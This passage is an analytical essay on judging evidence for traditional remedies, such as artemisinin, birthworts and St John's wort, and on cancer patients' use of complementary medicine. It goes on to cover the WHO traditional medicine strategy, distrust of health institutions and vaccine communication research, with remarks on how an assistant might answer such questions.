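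Artemisinin, now the basis of the standard malaria drugs, was discovered by testing traditional remedies. During a Chinese government search for new malaria drugs, the chemist Tu Youyou and her team tested plants named in classical medical texts and folk recipes. Extracts of sweet wormwood, *Artemisia annua*, worked in some experiments and failed in others. A fourth-century handbook described soaking the herb in cold water and wringing out the juice, and Tu suspected that the heat of the usual extraction was destroying the active ingredient. Her team switched to a solvent that boils at a low temperature, and the new extract cleared malaria parasites from infected animals before going on to trials in patients.

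Defenders of traditional medicine often cite this history, and Wong and colleagues credit traditional knowledge with an essential role in it. The history shows that old texts can contain clues that chemists would otherwise miss. But the team also tested many other recipes from similar sources that failed, and it needed experiments to find out which ones worked.

Artemisinin drugs work against malaria, but WHO does not support using leaves of the source plant, *Artemisia*, in any form to prevent or treat the disease. The amount of artemisinin varies from plant to plant and from brew to brew, and it dissolves poorly in water, so a cup of tea may contain too little to kill all the parasites. The patient may seem cured when the fever drops, but it can return as the surviving parasites multiply. Repeated low doses could also help resistant parasites spread, which would make the drugs less effective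 for other patients. Supporters of the tea say that other compounds in the leaf may add to its effect, a claim that trials would need to test. They also say that some villages have no reliable supply of the drugs. That is a good reason to supply them, but a poor reason to tell a parent that the tea is an adequate substitute, since malaria can kill a young child within days.

Aristolochic acid occurs in birthworts, plants that both Chinese and European healers have long used. In the early 1990s, kidney specialists in Belgium noticed that young women were losing kidney function unusually fast for no obvious reason. The women had all taken slimming capsules from the same clinic, which had recently added Chinese herbs to its formula. Chemical analysis suggested that a supplier had mixed up two plants with similar Chinese names and delivered a birthwort instead of the intended herb. Dozens of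 women were affected, and many needed dialysis or a transplant. Doctors later found urinary tract cancers in many of them.

There was no trial, and no one could ethically run one. The evidence against the herb is a cluster of patients with an unusual illness, an exposure they shared, a toxin that causes the same damage in animals, and traces of that toxin bound to the patients' DNA. Together these are about as convincing as a trial would be. Healers had used birthworts for centuries without linking them to kidney failure. Tradition is not to blame for how these women took the herb, though, because they took it by mistake and for slimming, which was never its traditional use. Wong and colleagues suggest catching such mix-ups with DNA barcoding, which identifies a plant from a short stretch of its genetic code. Barcoding would have caught the error in Belgium, but it doesn't show whether a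 correctly labelled plant is poisonous.

St John's wort, a yellow-flowered herb, does better than a placebo against mild to moderate depression in many trials. Its main danger comes from other medicines that a person takes with it. One of its ingredients prompts the liver and gut to make more of an enzyme that breaks down a wide range of drugs. For a drug taken regularly, the average level in the blood is roughly:

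C = R / CL

Here R is the rate at which the drug enters the blood, and CL is its clearance, the volume of blood cleared of the drug per hour. If the herb doubles CL, C falls by half even if the patient takes every tablet. This can make a contraceptive pill or HIV treatment fail, and doctors have reported transplant patients who began to reject their organ after starting the herb. The effect takes a week or two to build up and about as long to fade. Stopping the herb abruptly is also risky, because if a doctor has raised the dose of the other drug to compensate, its level may then climb too high.

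Traditional healers could not have discovered these interactions, because most of the drugs involved are only a few decades old. The interactions also mean that adding a remedy to ordinary treatment is not automatically the safe option. When someone mentions St John's wort, an assistant should ask what else they take before discussing whether the herb works.

### Cancer: using a remedy instead of treatment, or alongside it

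Using a traditional remedy in place of conventional treatment is usually more dangerous than the remedy itself. Some of the best data on this come from studies of "complementary and alternative medicine" (CAM) among American cancer patients. CAM is a much wider category than traditional medicine. According to Epocrates' *Does the use of complementary and alternative medicine compromise survival* (2026), it includes dietary supplements, meditation, yoga and acupuncture.

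The largest recent cohort study, by Ayoade and colleagues at Yale, used records of about 2.16 million women diagnosed with breast cancer between 2011 and 2021. HealthDay's *Use of Complementary and Alternative Medicine Cuts Survival With Breast Cancer* (2026) reports that 97.6 per cent of the women had only standard treatment, which the researchers confusingly call "traditional". Another 2.3 per cent had no treatment, fewer than 0.1 per cent had CAM alone, and fewer than 0.1 per cent had CAM with standard treatment.

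The researchers compared the groups with a hazard ratio, which divides one group's death rate by another's over the same period. The ratio for women who used CAM alone, compared with women who had standard treatment, was 3.67 (95 per cent confidence interval 3.03 to 4.44), after adjustment for recorded differences between the groups. The ratio of total deaths by a particular date can be different. If the hazard ratio stays constant, survival in the CAM group is survival in the standard-treatment group raised to the power 3.67. For example, if 90 per cent of women survive five years with standard treatment, about 68 per cent would survive with CAM alone, so deaths would rise from 10 in 100 to about 32.

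Nobody assigned these women to their groups, so some other difference between them, such as poverty or general health, may have affected both the choice of treatment and survival (confounding). Adjustment removes only the differences that hospitals recorded. But an unrecorded difference would have to be very large to explain a ratio of 3.67, and trials have shown that surgery and drugs for breast cancer save lives. Going without these treatments very probably caused much of the gap in survival.

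The result for women who combined CAM with standard treatment is harder to interpret. Their hazard ratio was 1.45 (1.22 to 1.72), which surprised the researchers, according to Cancerworld's *CAM use linked to higher mortality in breast cancer patients*. Many of these women were also missing part of their standard treatment, so it would be a mistake to conclude that yoga or a herbal supplement makes cancer more deadly. According to the study's abstract, which the French cancer institute reprints in Institut national du cancer (2026), 40.7 per cent of those with stage II cancer had endocrine therapy, which blocks the hormones that feed some tumours, compared with 65.2 per cent of women who had standard treatment only. The abstract also says that combined users had less radiation, but its percentages show that they had more, so either the statement or the percentages must be wrong.

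We can estimate how much the missing hormone treatment might explain. Suppose skipping it doubles a woman's rate of death and the groups are otherwise alike. The hazard ratio between them would then be about:

(0.407 + 0.593 × 2) / (0.652 + 0.348 × 2) = 1.18

That is less than half of the excess. Skipping the treatment could produce 1.45 by itself only if it multiplied the rate of death about sixfold, which is implausible, especially as some of these women had tumours that don't respond to hormones. Other missed treatments, hidden differences between the women or harm from the remedies themselves must also have contributed.

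An earlier cohort study by Johnson and colleagues (2018), summarised in AJMC's *Refusing Conventional Cancer Treatment for CAM Carries More Risk, Study Says*, looked at patients with curable cancers who had received at least one standard treatment. Those who also used CAM were more likely to refuse another part of their treatment and had a higher risk of death. When the researchers adjusted for delayed and refused treatment, the hazard ratio for CAM was 1.39 (interval 0.83 to 2.33) and no longer statistically significant.

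The interval runs from a 17 per cent lower rate of death to more than double, so the result doesn't prove that CAM is harmless for patients who also accept their treatment, though some people read it that way. In the terms used above, the safety of CAM alongside full treatment is still close to untested. The study does suggest that refused treatment accounts for a good part of the harm. But it can't show whether the remedies led patients to refuse treatment, or whether existing distrust of the treatment led them both to refuse it and to turn to remedies. In the second case, persuading a patient to give up her herbs would not bring her back to chemotherapy.

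Both cohorts also depend on what doctors wrote down. According to Gizmodo's *Study on Alt-Med Breast Cancer Treatments Finds a Grim Side Effect*, Boffa, one of the Yale researchers, said that recorded use was lower than the team expected and that patients may not be telling their doctors about it. A doctor is probably more likely to note a herbal regime when a patient gives it as her reason for declining surgery than when she drinks ginger tea between chemotherapy sessions. If so, the recorded "combined" group contains too many patients who refused a conventional treatment, and its results look worse than those of ordinary users.

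When someone in cancer treatment asks an assistant about a herb, it matters more whether she is skipping or delaying any of her treatment, and whether the herb could interact with her drugs, than whether the herb "works". She is less likely to answer questions about either honestly if the assistant shows disapproval of the herb.

### The WHO strategy and the dispute over evidence

The WHO traditional medicine strategy for 2025 to 2034 tries to set a common standard for such judgements. It rests on nine principles, which WHO's *Traditional, complementary and integrative medicine (TCI)* lists. Four of them bear directly on the split between facts and values, and the draft of December 2024 explains what each was meant to cover:

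- *Evidence-based.* Decisions should rest on the best available evidence of safety and effectiveness "from research and practices", and take account of cost, fairness and acceptability.
- *The right to health and autonomy.* People have a right to make their own health decisions, which requires support for informed choices.
- *Indigenous Peoples' rights.* Indigenous peoples have a right to their traditional medicines and health practices, and to conserve the plants these depend on.
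- *Culture and health.* Health services should fit the preferences and cultural beliefs of the people who use them.

Respecting autonomy and relying on evidence conflict less than they seem to. A community has the right to keep a practice even if a trial finds that it doesn't work. Autonomy also depends on evidence, because nobody can make an informed choice about a tea for malaria without knowing that the parasites may survive it.

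Member states disagreed about how strict the evidence requirements should be. Some wanted to regulate traditional medicine exactly like any other medicine, while others wanted almost the opposite, Rudi Eggers, a WHO director, told Davison (2025) in *WHO adopts new global strategy on traditional medicine*. A change in the strategy's wording seems to reflect this disagreement. The draft would have applied the "same stringent regulatory standards" to traditional products used for medical purposes. The adopted strategy, according to Wong and colleagues, all of them WHO staff, calls for the highest scientific and regulatory standards "as appropriate to national requirements". The added phrase leaves each government to decide what "highest" means, even though the word sounds stricter than "same". *Regulatory frameworks and evidence requirements* (2025), which compares the rules for traditional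 products, notes that they already differ greatly between countries.

Davison also quotes the adopted text as saying that it "consistently refutes any claims that are not supported by scientific evidence". Taken literally, this confuses a claim that lacks support with one that has been disproved, as the phrase "no evidence" also does. An unsupported claim may deserve no place in a health service, but refuting it requires a study that could have found a benefit and didn't.

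The case for other research methods is that many healers choose a mixture for each patient, change it as the illness develops, and combine it with diet, massage or prayer. A trial that gives everyone the same capsule doesn't test what these healers do. Wong and colleagues argue that this makes conventional methods hard to apply, and say that the strategy promotes adaptive trials, in which researchers follow rules fixed in advance to change doses or groups as results come in. The draft also mentions "real-world data", such as ordinary patient records. A delegate from Thailand, whom Shetty quotes, wanted methods suited to oral traditions "to ensure scientific rigour".

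HIFA's *BMJ Editorial* (2026) reproduces extracts from a BMJ editorial of 30 June 2026, which argues that the strategy lowers the standard of evidence. The editorial says the strategy endorses observational studies and real-world data "instead of" randomised trials, and lets governments pay for treatments before anyone has shown that they are safe and effective. Science-Based Medicine, a blog critical of alternative medicine, goes further and calls the strategy a way to promote pseudoscience in the language of evidence.

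The editorial overstates its first charge. Adaptive trials are still trials, usually randomised ones, and the draft calls for governments to register clinical trials of traditional medicine. Researchers can also randomise patients when treatment is individualised. They can send half the patients to a healer, who treats each as she sees fit, and the other half to ordinary care, then compare the two groups. This would show whether the healer's treatment as a whole helps, but not which part of it does.

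The critics have a stronger case on real-world data. In cancer cohorts with records of more than two million women, researchers could not tell whether using CAM alongside treatment did any harm, because the women who used it differed from those who didn't. Records of people who drink a herbal tea would be no better at showing a modest benefit. Such records are far more useful for finding harm that is rare or slow to appear, which trials are poor at detecting, so the choice of method should depend on the claim being tested.

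The objection about timing also has merit. "Best available evidence" sets no minimum standard, and for an untested remedy it may be just a few testimonials. The strategy contains no funding figures, as Shetty reports, and neither WHO nor any government pledged new money for research when the Assembly adopted it. If governments bring remedies into their health services faster than anyone pays to test them, many patients will get untested treatments with official approval. The editorial adds that billions of people probably rely on such remedies because they have little access to anything else, which is hardly the informed choice that the principle of autonomy describes.

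Other critics think the strategy asks for too much science. The People's Health Movement, a network of health activists, shares Medicus Mundi's objection to scientific validation and wants communities to lead the research themselves (PHM, 2025). It also wants protection for their land and their collective rights to their knowledge. Outsiders have profited from such knowledge before, and Wong and colleagues cite turmeric and neem as cases of misappropriation. These are strong arguments about who should own knowledge, decide what to study and share in any profit. But they don't provide another way to find out whether a tea clears malaria parasites, and community members have the most at stake in the answer.

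Ashworth and Cloatre argue in *Enacting a depoliticised alterity* that WHO has increasingly made its acceptance of traditional medicine conditional on standardisation, which fits badly with practices that vary from healer to healer. Better trials would not remove this problem. Regulators need a product with a fixed dose before they can approve it, so researchers tend to study capsules and extracts. A good result for a capsule is weak evidence about a tea brewed at home from home-grown plants, at an unmeasured strength.

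## Distrust of medical institutions and what it is evidence for

Hardly any parents can check a trial or a cohort study themselves, so they learn what researchers have found about a remedy or a vaccine through people and institutions they may not trust. Vaccines depend on trust more than most treatments do. A mother can see whether a tea settles her child, but a vaccinated child who stays well looks just like an unvaccinated child who was never exposed to the virus. In a research summary for the Cato Institute, the economists Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann point out that herd immunity, the protection people get when most of those around them are immune, makes it hard or impossible to learn from experience whether a vaccine works.

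### Missing facts, broken trust and the sacred body

Health officials have often assumed that people who hesitate over vaccines lack correct information. The University of Guelph's *Philosophy professor pens new book on vaccine hesitancy* (2021) reports that the philosopher Maya Goldenberg began with the same assumption but came to think that the main problem was mistrust. She argues this in her book *Vaccine Hesitancy* (2021). Pielke's *Vaccine Hesitancy and the War on Science* describes the two accounts Goldenberg contrasts. On the "war on science" account, people are ignorant or biased and others mislead them for money or power, so the remedy is to correct the errors and discredit whoever spreads them. On the "crisis of trust" account, which Goldenberg defends, the agencies and experts have to change.

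It is hard to tell which account fits a particular person by asking what she believes, because someone who distrusts the CDC probably doesn't read its leaflets and so may also have false beliefs about vaccines. The accounts differ on how much a better leaflet would achieve. It would achieve a lot if she only lacks facts, but very little if she distrusts whoever wrote it.

One weakness of explaining vaccine hesitancy as a "crisis of trust" is that the phrase covers both distrust caused by an institution's bad behavior and distrust caused by lies about it. Goldenberg's list of causes includes research fraud, company-sponsored studies and discrimination in health care, but also anti-vaccine rhetoric and social media. Distrust is warranted only when the institution's own record gives good reason for it.

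Kieffer (2026), a scholar of religion, offers a third account in *Vaccine Hesitancy is More Like a Religion than a Disease*. She writes that hesitant Americans generally accept that epidemic diseases are harmful and that most vaccines work, but are disturbed by the thought that a vaccine also does other, hidden things to a pure body. She traces the modern American movement to 1982, when a documentary claimed that the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus had left children with permanent neurological disorders. Parents who campaigned for a safer vaccine told their stories much as evangelical Christians tell of being saved, and spoke of a few children sacrificed to protect the herd. Later, many mothers came to see decisions about vaccines as a test of whether they had done their duty. She adds that no scripture warns against vaccines, and that the religious communities where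 measles broke out in the 2010s had absorbed these ideas from the wider culture.

Kieffer defines religion so broadly that it includes health food and wellness products, and almost any strong feeling about a child's body would fit her definition. But her account does explain why a parent might be unmoved to hear that the measles vaccine is 97 per cent effective, since the parent may never have doubted that it works. Researchers can still test the claim that a vaccine damages the brain, although the belief that a child's body deserves protection from contamination is a value. Kieffer advises health workers to treat claims about side effects as existential concerns, but an assistant that did only that would leave a parent's factual question unanswered.

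### Misconduct and its effects

Economists have tried to measure how far real misconduct by medical or government institutions changed what people did afterwards. The best-known case is the Tuskegee study. From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service observed 399 Black men with syphilis in Alabama to see what the disease did without treatment, and it carried on after an effective treatment existed. Alsan and Wanamaker (2016), in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, estimated what happened after the public learned of this in 1972. They compared older Black men with other groups, before and after the disclosure, at different distances from the study's victims. In simplified form:

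effect = (change for older Black men − change for other groups, near the victims) − (the same difference, far from the victims)

The subtractions remove anything that affected everyone in a region, and anything that affected older Black men equally across the country. The remaining effect was a rise in mistrust and deaths among older Black men, and a fall in their visits to doctors. Alsan and Wanamaker estimate that life expectancy at age 45 fell by up to 1.5 years for Black men, about 35 per cent of the gap between Black and white men in 1980.

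The estimate assumes that no other change after 1972 affected only the older Black men near the victims. If a hospital that mainly served Black patients had closed in the area, the data could look much the same. Kaestner, in *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment* (2024), reexamined the data and concluded that the theory was unsupported, the methods were faulty, and the original paper gives no credible evidence that Tuskegee raised Black men's mortality. He accepts that the experiment could plausibly have created mistrust.

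Distrust also doesn't always lead people to refuse. Claudio (2007), in *Environmental Justice*, describes a survey by the Tuskegee Legacy Project in which Black respondents were more afraid than white respondents of taking part in medical research, but no less willing. The research team was testing the common assumption that Black Americans are less willing to take part, and it measured willingness and fear on separate scales.

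In a more recent case of misconduct, the CIA ran a fake vaccination drive in Abbottabad, Pakistan, in 2011. It hoped to get DNA from children in the compound where it suspected Osama bin Laden was hiding. *The Guardian* revealed the scheme that July. The Pakistani Taliban, who had attacked vaccination for years, used the news to accuse health workers of spying and to repeat the claim that polio vaccination was a plot to sterilise Muslim girls.

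*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) compared children born before and after the disclosure, in districts where Islamist parties had won many votes and districts where they had won few. Vaccination rates fell by 23 to 39 per cent in districts with strong Islamist support (the 90th percentile) relative to those with weak support (the 10th). Parents also became less likely to consult formal health workers when a child was ill. The number of vaccination drives and health facilities changed similarly in both groups of districts, so a shortage of vaccine or staff is an unlikely explanation.

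This design compares districts, so it doesn't measure the fall for Pakistan as a whole. It also can't separate the effect of the ruse from that of the propaganda that followed. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann attribute the fall to the two together, saying that the true story of the ruse made false claims easier to believe. The decline was larger for girls than for boys, which suggests that some parents believed the rumour about sterilisation.

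The longest-lasting effects come from Central Africa. Between 1921 and 1956, French colonial teams forced millions of villagers to undergo examinations and injections against sleeping sickness, a deadly disease spread by tsetse flies. The drugs worked poorly if at all, and their side effects included blindness, gangrene and death. *The Legacy of Colonial Medicine in Central Africa* (Lowes and Montero, 2021) uses military archives to count the years in which the teams visited each area of what are now five countries, and compares these counts with recent surveys of families there. On average, 15 years of visits was associated with a drop of 5.8 percentage points in the share of nine standard vaccinations that young children had received, from a mean of about half. It was also associated with a rise of 5.4 points in refusals of a free blood test for anaemia or HIV, which Lowes and Montero treat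 as a sign of distrust.

The teams may have gone more often to places that already differed in some way that affects vaccination today. To address this, Lowes and Montero used only the differences in visits that could be predicted from how much better the soil suits cassava than millet. Cassava has to be soaked before people can eat it, which takes them to places where tsetse flies live, and colonial officials had noticed that sleeping sickness was common where people grew it. Areas with soil better suited to cassava therefore got more visits, for a reason that should have little to do with vaccination decades later. With this method, Lowes and Montero estimated the effect of 15 years of visits at 12.5 points for vaccination and 8.2 for refusals. They also checked the part of Cameroon that Britain had ruled, which had no such campaigns, and found that soil predicted neither outcome there.

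The direction of these results is more convincing than their size. Teams visited an area for about fifteen years on average, and only 4.8 per cent of the whole sample refused a test. Subtracting the 5.4 points attributed to fifteen years of visits would put the refusal rate below zero in a place that no team ever visited. But the researchers also found that people from heavily visited areas trusted their neighbours, the police and local government as much as anyone else did. Among World Bank projects in those areas, only the health projects did worse. A general ignorance of science or suspicion of authority would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

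### How much a distrusted source can show

Whether such a history should change anyone's mind about a measles vaccine is a separate question, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, helps to answer it. Let p be the probability a parent gives to "this vaccine is safe" before an agency speaks. Let t be how often the agency would say "safe" if the vaccine were safe, and f how often it would say so if it weren't. After hearing "safe", she should believe it with probability:

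(t × p) / (t × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose p is 0.5 and t is 0.95. If she trusts the agency to admit a problem, f might be 0.05, and her belief rises to 0.95. If she thinks it would probably hide a problem, f might be 0.6, and her belief rises only to about 0.61. If she thinks it would say "safe" whether or not that was true, her belief stays at 0.5.

Nothing an agency did in the past can push her below 0.5 by this route unless f is greater than t, meaning the agency says "safe" more often about dangerous vaccines than about safe ones. To do that, it would have to know the truth and reverse it. A company with something to sell, or an official protecting his job, says "safe" whether or not the vaccine is, so distrust removes support for the claim without supporting the opposite claim. Someone who reasons "they say it's safe, so it must be dangerous" is assuming that the agency knows the truth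 very well and consistently lies about it.

Losing support can still reasonably lower a belief. A parent who was at 0.95 only because the agency said so should fall back to 0.5 if she learns that it always says "safe". She has lost her reason for confidence but has no new reason for alarm, and she can look for other sources. Three independent sources of the doubtful kind, each with f at 0.6, would bring her from 0.5 to about 0.80. Seven would bring her to 0.96, slightly above her original 0.95. If the sources aren't independent, and three agencies repeat the same review, they count as one source and she should rise only to 0.61.

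Under the formula, two people can also reasonably disagree. A Black American who knows about Tuskegee has more reason than a white American to think that health officials would hide a danger to people like him, so he may set f higher. But officials harmed the men in that study by withholding an effective treatment. That is a reason to watch officials closely, not a good reason to go without an effective vaccine.

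The CIA's ruse likewise gave Pakistani families a reason to turn away a vaccination team, since the team might have had another purpose, but it was not evidence that the polio vaccine sterilises girls. The villagers of Central Africa had the strongest grounds for distrust of any of these groups, because they saw what the injections did. Their experience was direct evidence about those drugs, but it is relevant to a measles vaccine today only as far as today's health workers resemble the colonial teams, and reasonable people can disagree about that.

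### CDC, the courts and the medical societies

American parents now have official sources that contradict each other. On its revised page, the CDC calls it unproven that vaccines do not cause autism and accuses health authorities of having ignored studies that support a link. Patient Care Online (2025) reports that the agency has also begun its own assessment of the causes of autism. KFF Health News reports that the health department's spokesman didn't respond when asked for a specific study that shows a link. In response to the change, the president of the American Academy of Pediatrics said that independent researchers in seven countries had carried out more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people, and that they show no link (Michigan Public, *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism*, 2025).

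Under Bayes' rule, the revised page seems to deserve very little weight. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, has long claimed that vaccines cause autism. Suppose an agency under him would publish such doubts 90 per cent of the time if a link existed and 80 per cent of the time if it didn't. Someone who put the chance of a link at 1 per cent before reading the page should put it at about 1.1 per cent afterwards. CDC's continued statement that the measles vaccine works deserves more weight, because it runs against the secretary's known views. Perhaps nobody has rewritten that page yet, in which case it still reflects the judgement of the agency's earlier staff.

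A parent who distrusted the old CDC could make the same argument about its earlier denial of a link, saying it would have published the denial whether or not it was true. Research from seven countries should reassure her more than the agency's name. Even if each country's research deserved only the doubtful rating, with f at 0.6, her confidence that there is no link would rise from 0.5 to 0.96 if the results were independent. They are not fully independent, because researchers share methods and journals, but no single health department, including CDC, controlled them all.

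The childhood vaccine schedule is also in dispute. In June 2025 Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises CDC on vaccines and replaced them. On 5 January 2026 CDC reduced the number of vaccines it routinely recommends for children. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical societies were already suing. On 16 March a federal judge, Brian Murphy, blocked the new schedule, Kennedy's appointment of 13 members and every vote they had taken, according to the Academy's *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments* (2026). Those votes would include the one in September 2025 against using the combined MMRV vaccine for a first dose.

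*A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health*, from Your Local Epidemiologist, gives three grounds for the judge's ruling. CDC had bypassed the committee, which federal law requires it to involve. The committee was unbalanced, since only about 6 of its 15 members had meaningful expertise in vaccines. The government had also given no real reason for abandoning its usual process. These are findings about whether officials followed the rules, not about whether their advice on vaccines was medically sound. They still bear on how reliable the advice is, because a committee short of experts is more likely to be wrong, whichever way it leans.

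President Trump then tried another route, signing an executive order on 10 August that calls for cutting the federally recommended childhood vaccines from 17 to 11 and splitting the MMR vaccine into separate injections over several visits. WFAE's *Trump and RFK Jr. try again to upend vaccines for kids* (2026) reports that manufacturers don't offer separate injections in the United States and might need years to do so. Children whose parents wait for them are unprotected in the meantime. The order also directs the Justice Department to press states to require fewer vaccines for school. Andrew Racine, who had become the Academy's president, expected parents to ask whether the science had changed, and said it had not.

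The government appealed only against Murphy's decision on the appointees, not the part of his ruling that blocked the January schedule and the votes. A federal appeals court considered the appeal on 6 October but gave no decision that day. According to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026), the chief judge, David Barron, complained that Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to block the appointments. The committee had not met since December 2025, so CDC had no working panel to advise it.

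Opponents of the medical societies question their reliability too. Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group Kennedy used to work with, calls the Academy deeply conflicted. *Lawyers for RFK Jr. Ask Court to Allow CDC Vaccine Advisers*, in the group's newsletter tdefender, points out that the Academy takes money from the vaccine makers Pfizer, Moderna, Merck and Sanofi. That is a fair reason to raise f for the Academy's own endorsements. It is a much weaker reason to doubt 40 studies in seven countries, because the Academy had no part in most of them. By the same reasoning, a group that exists to oppose vaccines would probably warn against them whether or not they were dangerous, so its warnings are also weak evidence.

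TechTarget's *As vaccine hesitancy grows, can AI chatbots provide public health info?* reports a poll of 2,205 American adults by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation. Between 2022 and 2025, the share who trusted CDC's advice fell from 75 per cent to about 50. Trust in state agencies fell from 80 to 66 per cent, and in local ones from 82 to 70. The share who consider childhood vaccines safe fell much less, from 94 per cent in 2021–2022 to 89, although the share who consider them "very safe" fell from 70 to 57. Many people who stopped trusting the agency evidently had other reasons to consider the vaccines safe.

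We can't tell from these numbers why people lost trust, and they may have had opposite reasons. After the CDC changed its autism page, several doctors and public health advocates told CIDRAP News that the agency could no longer be trusted. So a user who writes "I don't trust the CDC" may doubt vaccines or be angry that the agency is casting doubt on them. An assistant that assumes such users doubt vaccines will lecture some who already accept them.

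### Citing the office or the studies

In ordinary times an assistant has good reason to cite an agency. A parent with a feverish child doesn't want to read 40 studies, and a panel of specialists who read all of them is less likely to be misled by one odd result than a language model that retrieves three. If the assistant names the agency, even a sceptical parent can check that it gave the advice.

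When health agencies contradict each other, an assistant that cites one of them without giving a reason is taking a side. The citation can also be out of date. A model trained on web pages written before November 2025 may tell a parent that, according to the CDC, there is no link between vaccines and autism. The assistant is right that there is no link, but a parent who checks will find that the CDC now contradicts it, which gives her a reason to distrust what the assistant said about both the CDC and autism.

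When asked whether a vaccine works or causes some harm, the assistant should therefore lead with the studies. It can tell her how many people they followed, in which countries, and how large an effect they could have missed. It can then add that CDC now disputes this conclusion and has not produced a study showing a link. It should mention the disagreement because she will probably hear of it elsewhere. But presenting the Academy and CDC as two equally good opinions would be false balance, which means treating a well-supported claim and a poorly supported one as equals.

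Some vaccine questions are about official rules, and medical studies can't answer them. Your Local Epidemiologist notes that several federal laws tie insurance coverage and free vaccines for children to the advisory committee's recommendations. If a father asks whether his insurer has to pay for a vaccine, or whether his son needs it for school, the assistant has to look up the current rule and give its date, because a court or a president may have changed it since the model was trained.

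A vaccine schedule depends on both evidence and values, since experts can read the same studies and still weigh the risks differently, as the CDC's committee and the American Academy of Pediatrics seem to have done over the MMRV vaccine. When a parent asks why the Academy and the government disagree about a vaccine, the assistant should check whether either has new evidence before it attributes the dispute to values. According to Your Local Epidemiologist, the government gave no new evidence in January.

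A distrustful parent can also apply the same formula to an AI assistant. If she suspects that it would call any vaccine safe, its reassurance gives her no evidence. An assistant that readily mentions the extra seizures after the combined MMRV vaccine has shown that it doesn't hide problems, which lowers f and makes its reassurance about autism more informative. If she asks two more chatbots and they agree, their answers may add little evidence, because developers trained all three on much of the same text.

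## What vaccine communication research shows

A parent who no longer trusts a health agency may still listen to her own doctor, a midwife or an imam. Researchers have tested what these people might say to her, and some of the results bear on how an assistant should word an answer. But the studies measure different outcomes. A parent can give up a false belief without becoming more willing to vaccinate, or say in a survey that she is willing but never book the appointment. Few of the studies checked vaccination records.

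### Correcting false beliefs

The simplest way to correct a false claim about vaccines is to name it, say that it is false and explain why. If a mother refuses a vaccine because she thinks it causes autism, correcting that belief should remove her reason to refuse. For years, many health communicators worried that corrections would backfire, making people more convinced of the false claim or less willing to vaccinate.

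Much of that worry goes back to one experiment, *Effective messages in vaccine promotion* (Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues, 2014), which surveyed 1,759 American parents online. It compared four messages in favour of the MMR vaccine with a text about feeding birds. The message that corrected the autism claim lowered belief in it, but the parents who had disliked vaccines most at the start became less willing to vaccinate a future child. According to NEJM Journal Watch, a message with a story about a 10-month-old with measles made parents more worried about side effects, and one with pictures of the diseases increased belief in the autism link. The experiment measured what parents said they would do, not whether their children got the vaccine.

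Psychologists have two explanations for why a correction might backfire. People may defend a belief that is part of their identity by coming up with new arguments for it. Or repeating a myth in order to deny it may make it more familiar, and familiar claims tend to seem true. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences* describes the most cited demonstration of this familiarity effect, an unpublished manuscript about an experiment with a flu vaccine flyer. Pluviano and colleagues (2017) seemed to find the effect again in *Misinformation lingers in memory*. They gave some participants a booklet that set ten vaccine myths beside the facts. A week later, those participants believed more strongly than a control group that vaccines cause autism and other harm.

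Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, repeated this experiment with the same materials and 380 British adults, about three times as many people as before. They added the condition most likely to backfire, in which people read the ten myths, labelled as myths, without any facts. No message increased false beliefs or hesitancy, either immediately or a week later. The booklet of myths and facts immediately reduced worry about side effects and belief in the autism link. A week later both were still lower than in the control group, but the differences were no longer statistically significant. The list of myths alone didn't clearly help, so the explanation probably matters more than the label.

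The same data show that chance variation can easily be mistaken for a backfire effect. In the control group, who had read only general advice about safer health care, 20 per cent had more false beliefs afterwards than before, compared with only 5 per cent of those who had read the myths and facts.

This doesn't quite settle what happens with strongly hesitant parents, the group in which Nyhan and colleagues saw the backfire. Ecker and colleagues also found no backfire among the third of their sample with the strongest objections to vaccines, but that group had only about 25 people per message, too few to detect a small backfire.

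The corrections also did not make people more willing to vaccinate, perhaps because most of them already meant to, or because the false belief was never their main reason for hesitating. In the earlier inequality, p × E × M > V, a correction about autism lowers V, which changes the decision only for a parent near her threshold. An assistant can safely repeat a user's false claim to correct it, as long as it also explains what is true, but its developer shouldn't expect the correction to change what the user does.

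### Opening with a presumption or a question

A doctor can bring up vaccines by announcing them as the next step, as in "Well, we have to do some shots". Researchers call this a presumptive opening. In a participatory opening, the doctor asks, "What do you want to do about shots?" A presumptive opening makes vaccination the default, so a parent has to speak up to avoid it, and many parents with mild doubts won't.

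Douglas Opel, a paediatrician in Seattle, and his colleagues filmed 111 vaccine discussions at children's check-ups, deliberately including many hesitant parents. *From package to protection* (Opel, 2014) reports that the doctor raised the subject in 93 of the discussions. Parents resisted after 18 of the 69 presumptive openings (26 per cent), which assumed the child would be vaccinated, and after 20 of the 24 participatory openings (83 per cent), which asked what the parent wanted to do. Healio's *Presumptive vaccine recommendations increased acceptance* (2013) reports that, after adjustment for other differences, the odds of resistance were 17.5 times as high with a participatory opening. The confidence interval ran from 1.2 to 253.5, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

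These doctors chose their own openings. A doctor who remembers that a mother refused last time will probably ask her what she wants, and in that case her doubts explain both the question and her resistance. Parents who voiced resistance also didn't always refuse. Half of the doctors kept to their recommendation when a parent objected, and 47 per cent of the parents who had resisted then accepted.

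Opel (2015) used filmed visits to compare parents' vaccine acceptance with their ratings of the visit. After a participatory opening, parents had much lower odds of accepting all the recommended vaccines (odds ratio 0.04) and much higher odds of rating the visit highly (odds ratio 17.3, interval 1.5 to 200.3). If that trade-off is real, it is a problem for any developer who trains an assistant on users' ratings. An assistant trained on ratings of these visits would have learned to use the participatory opening, even though fewer children got their vaccines after it.

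Critics object to the presumptive opening on ethical grounds. *Addressing vaccine hesitancy requires an ethically consistent health strategy* explains that this opening nudges parents towards a decision without their knowledge, although they can still refuse. Leask and colleagues replied to Opel that he had misrepresented shared decision-making, and that a method that relies on acquiescence could damage trust and reduce vaccination later.

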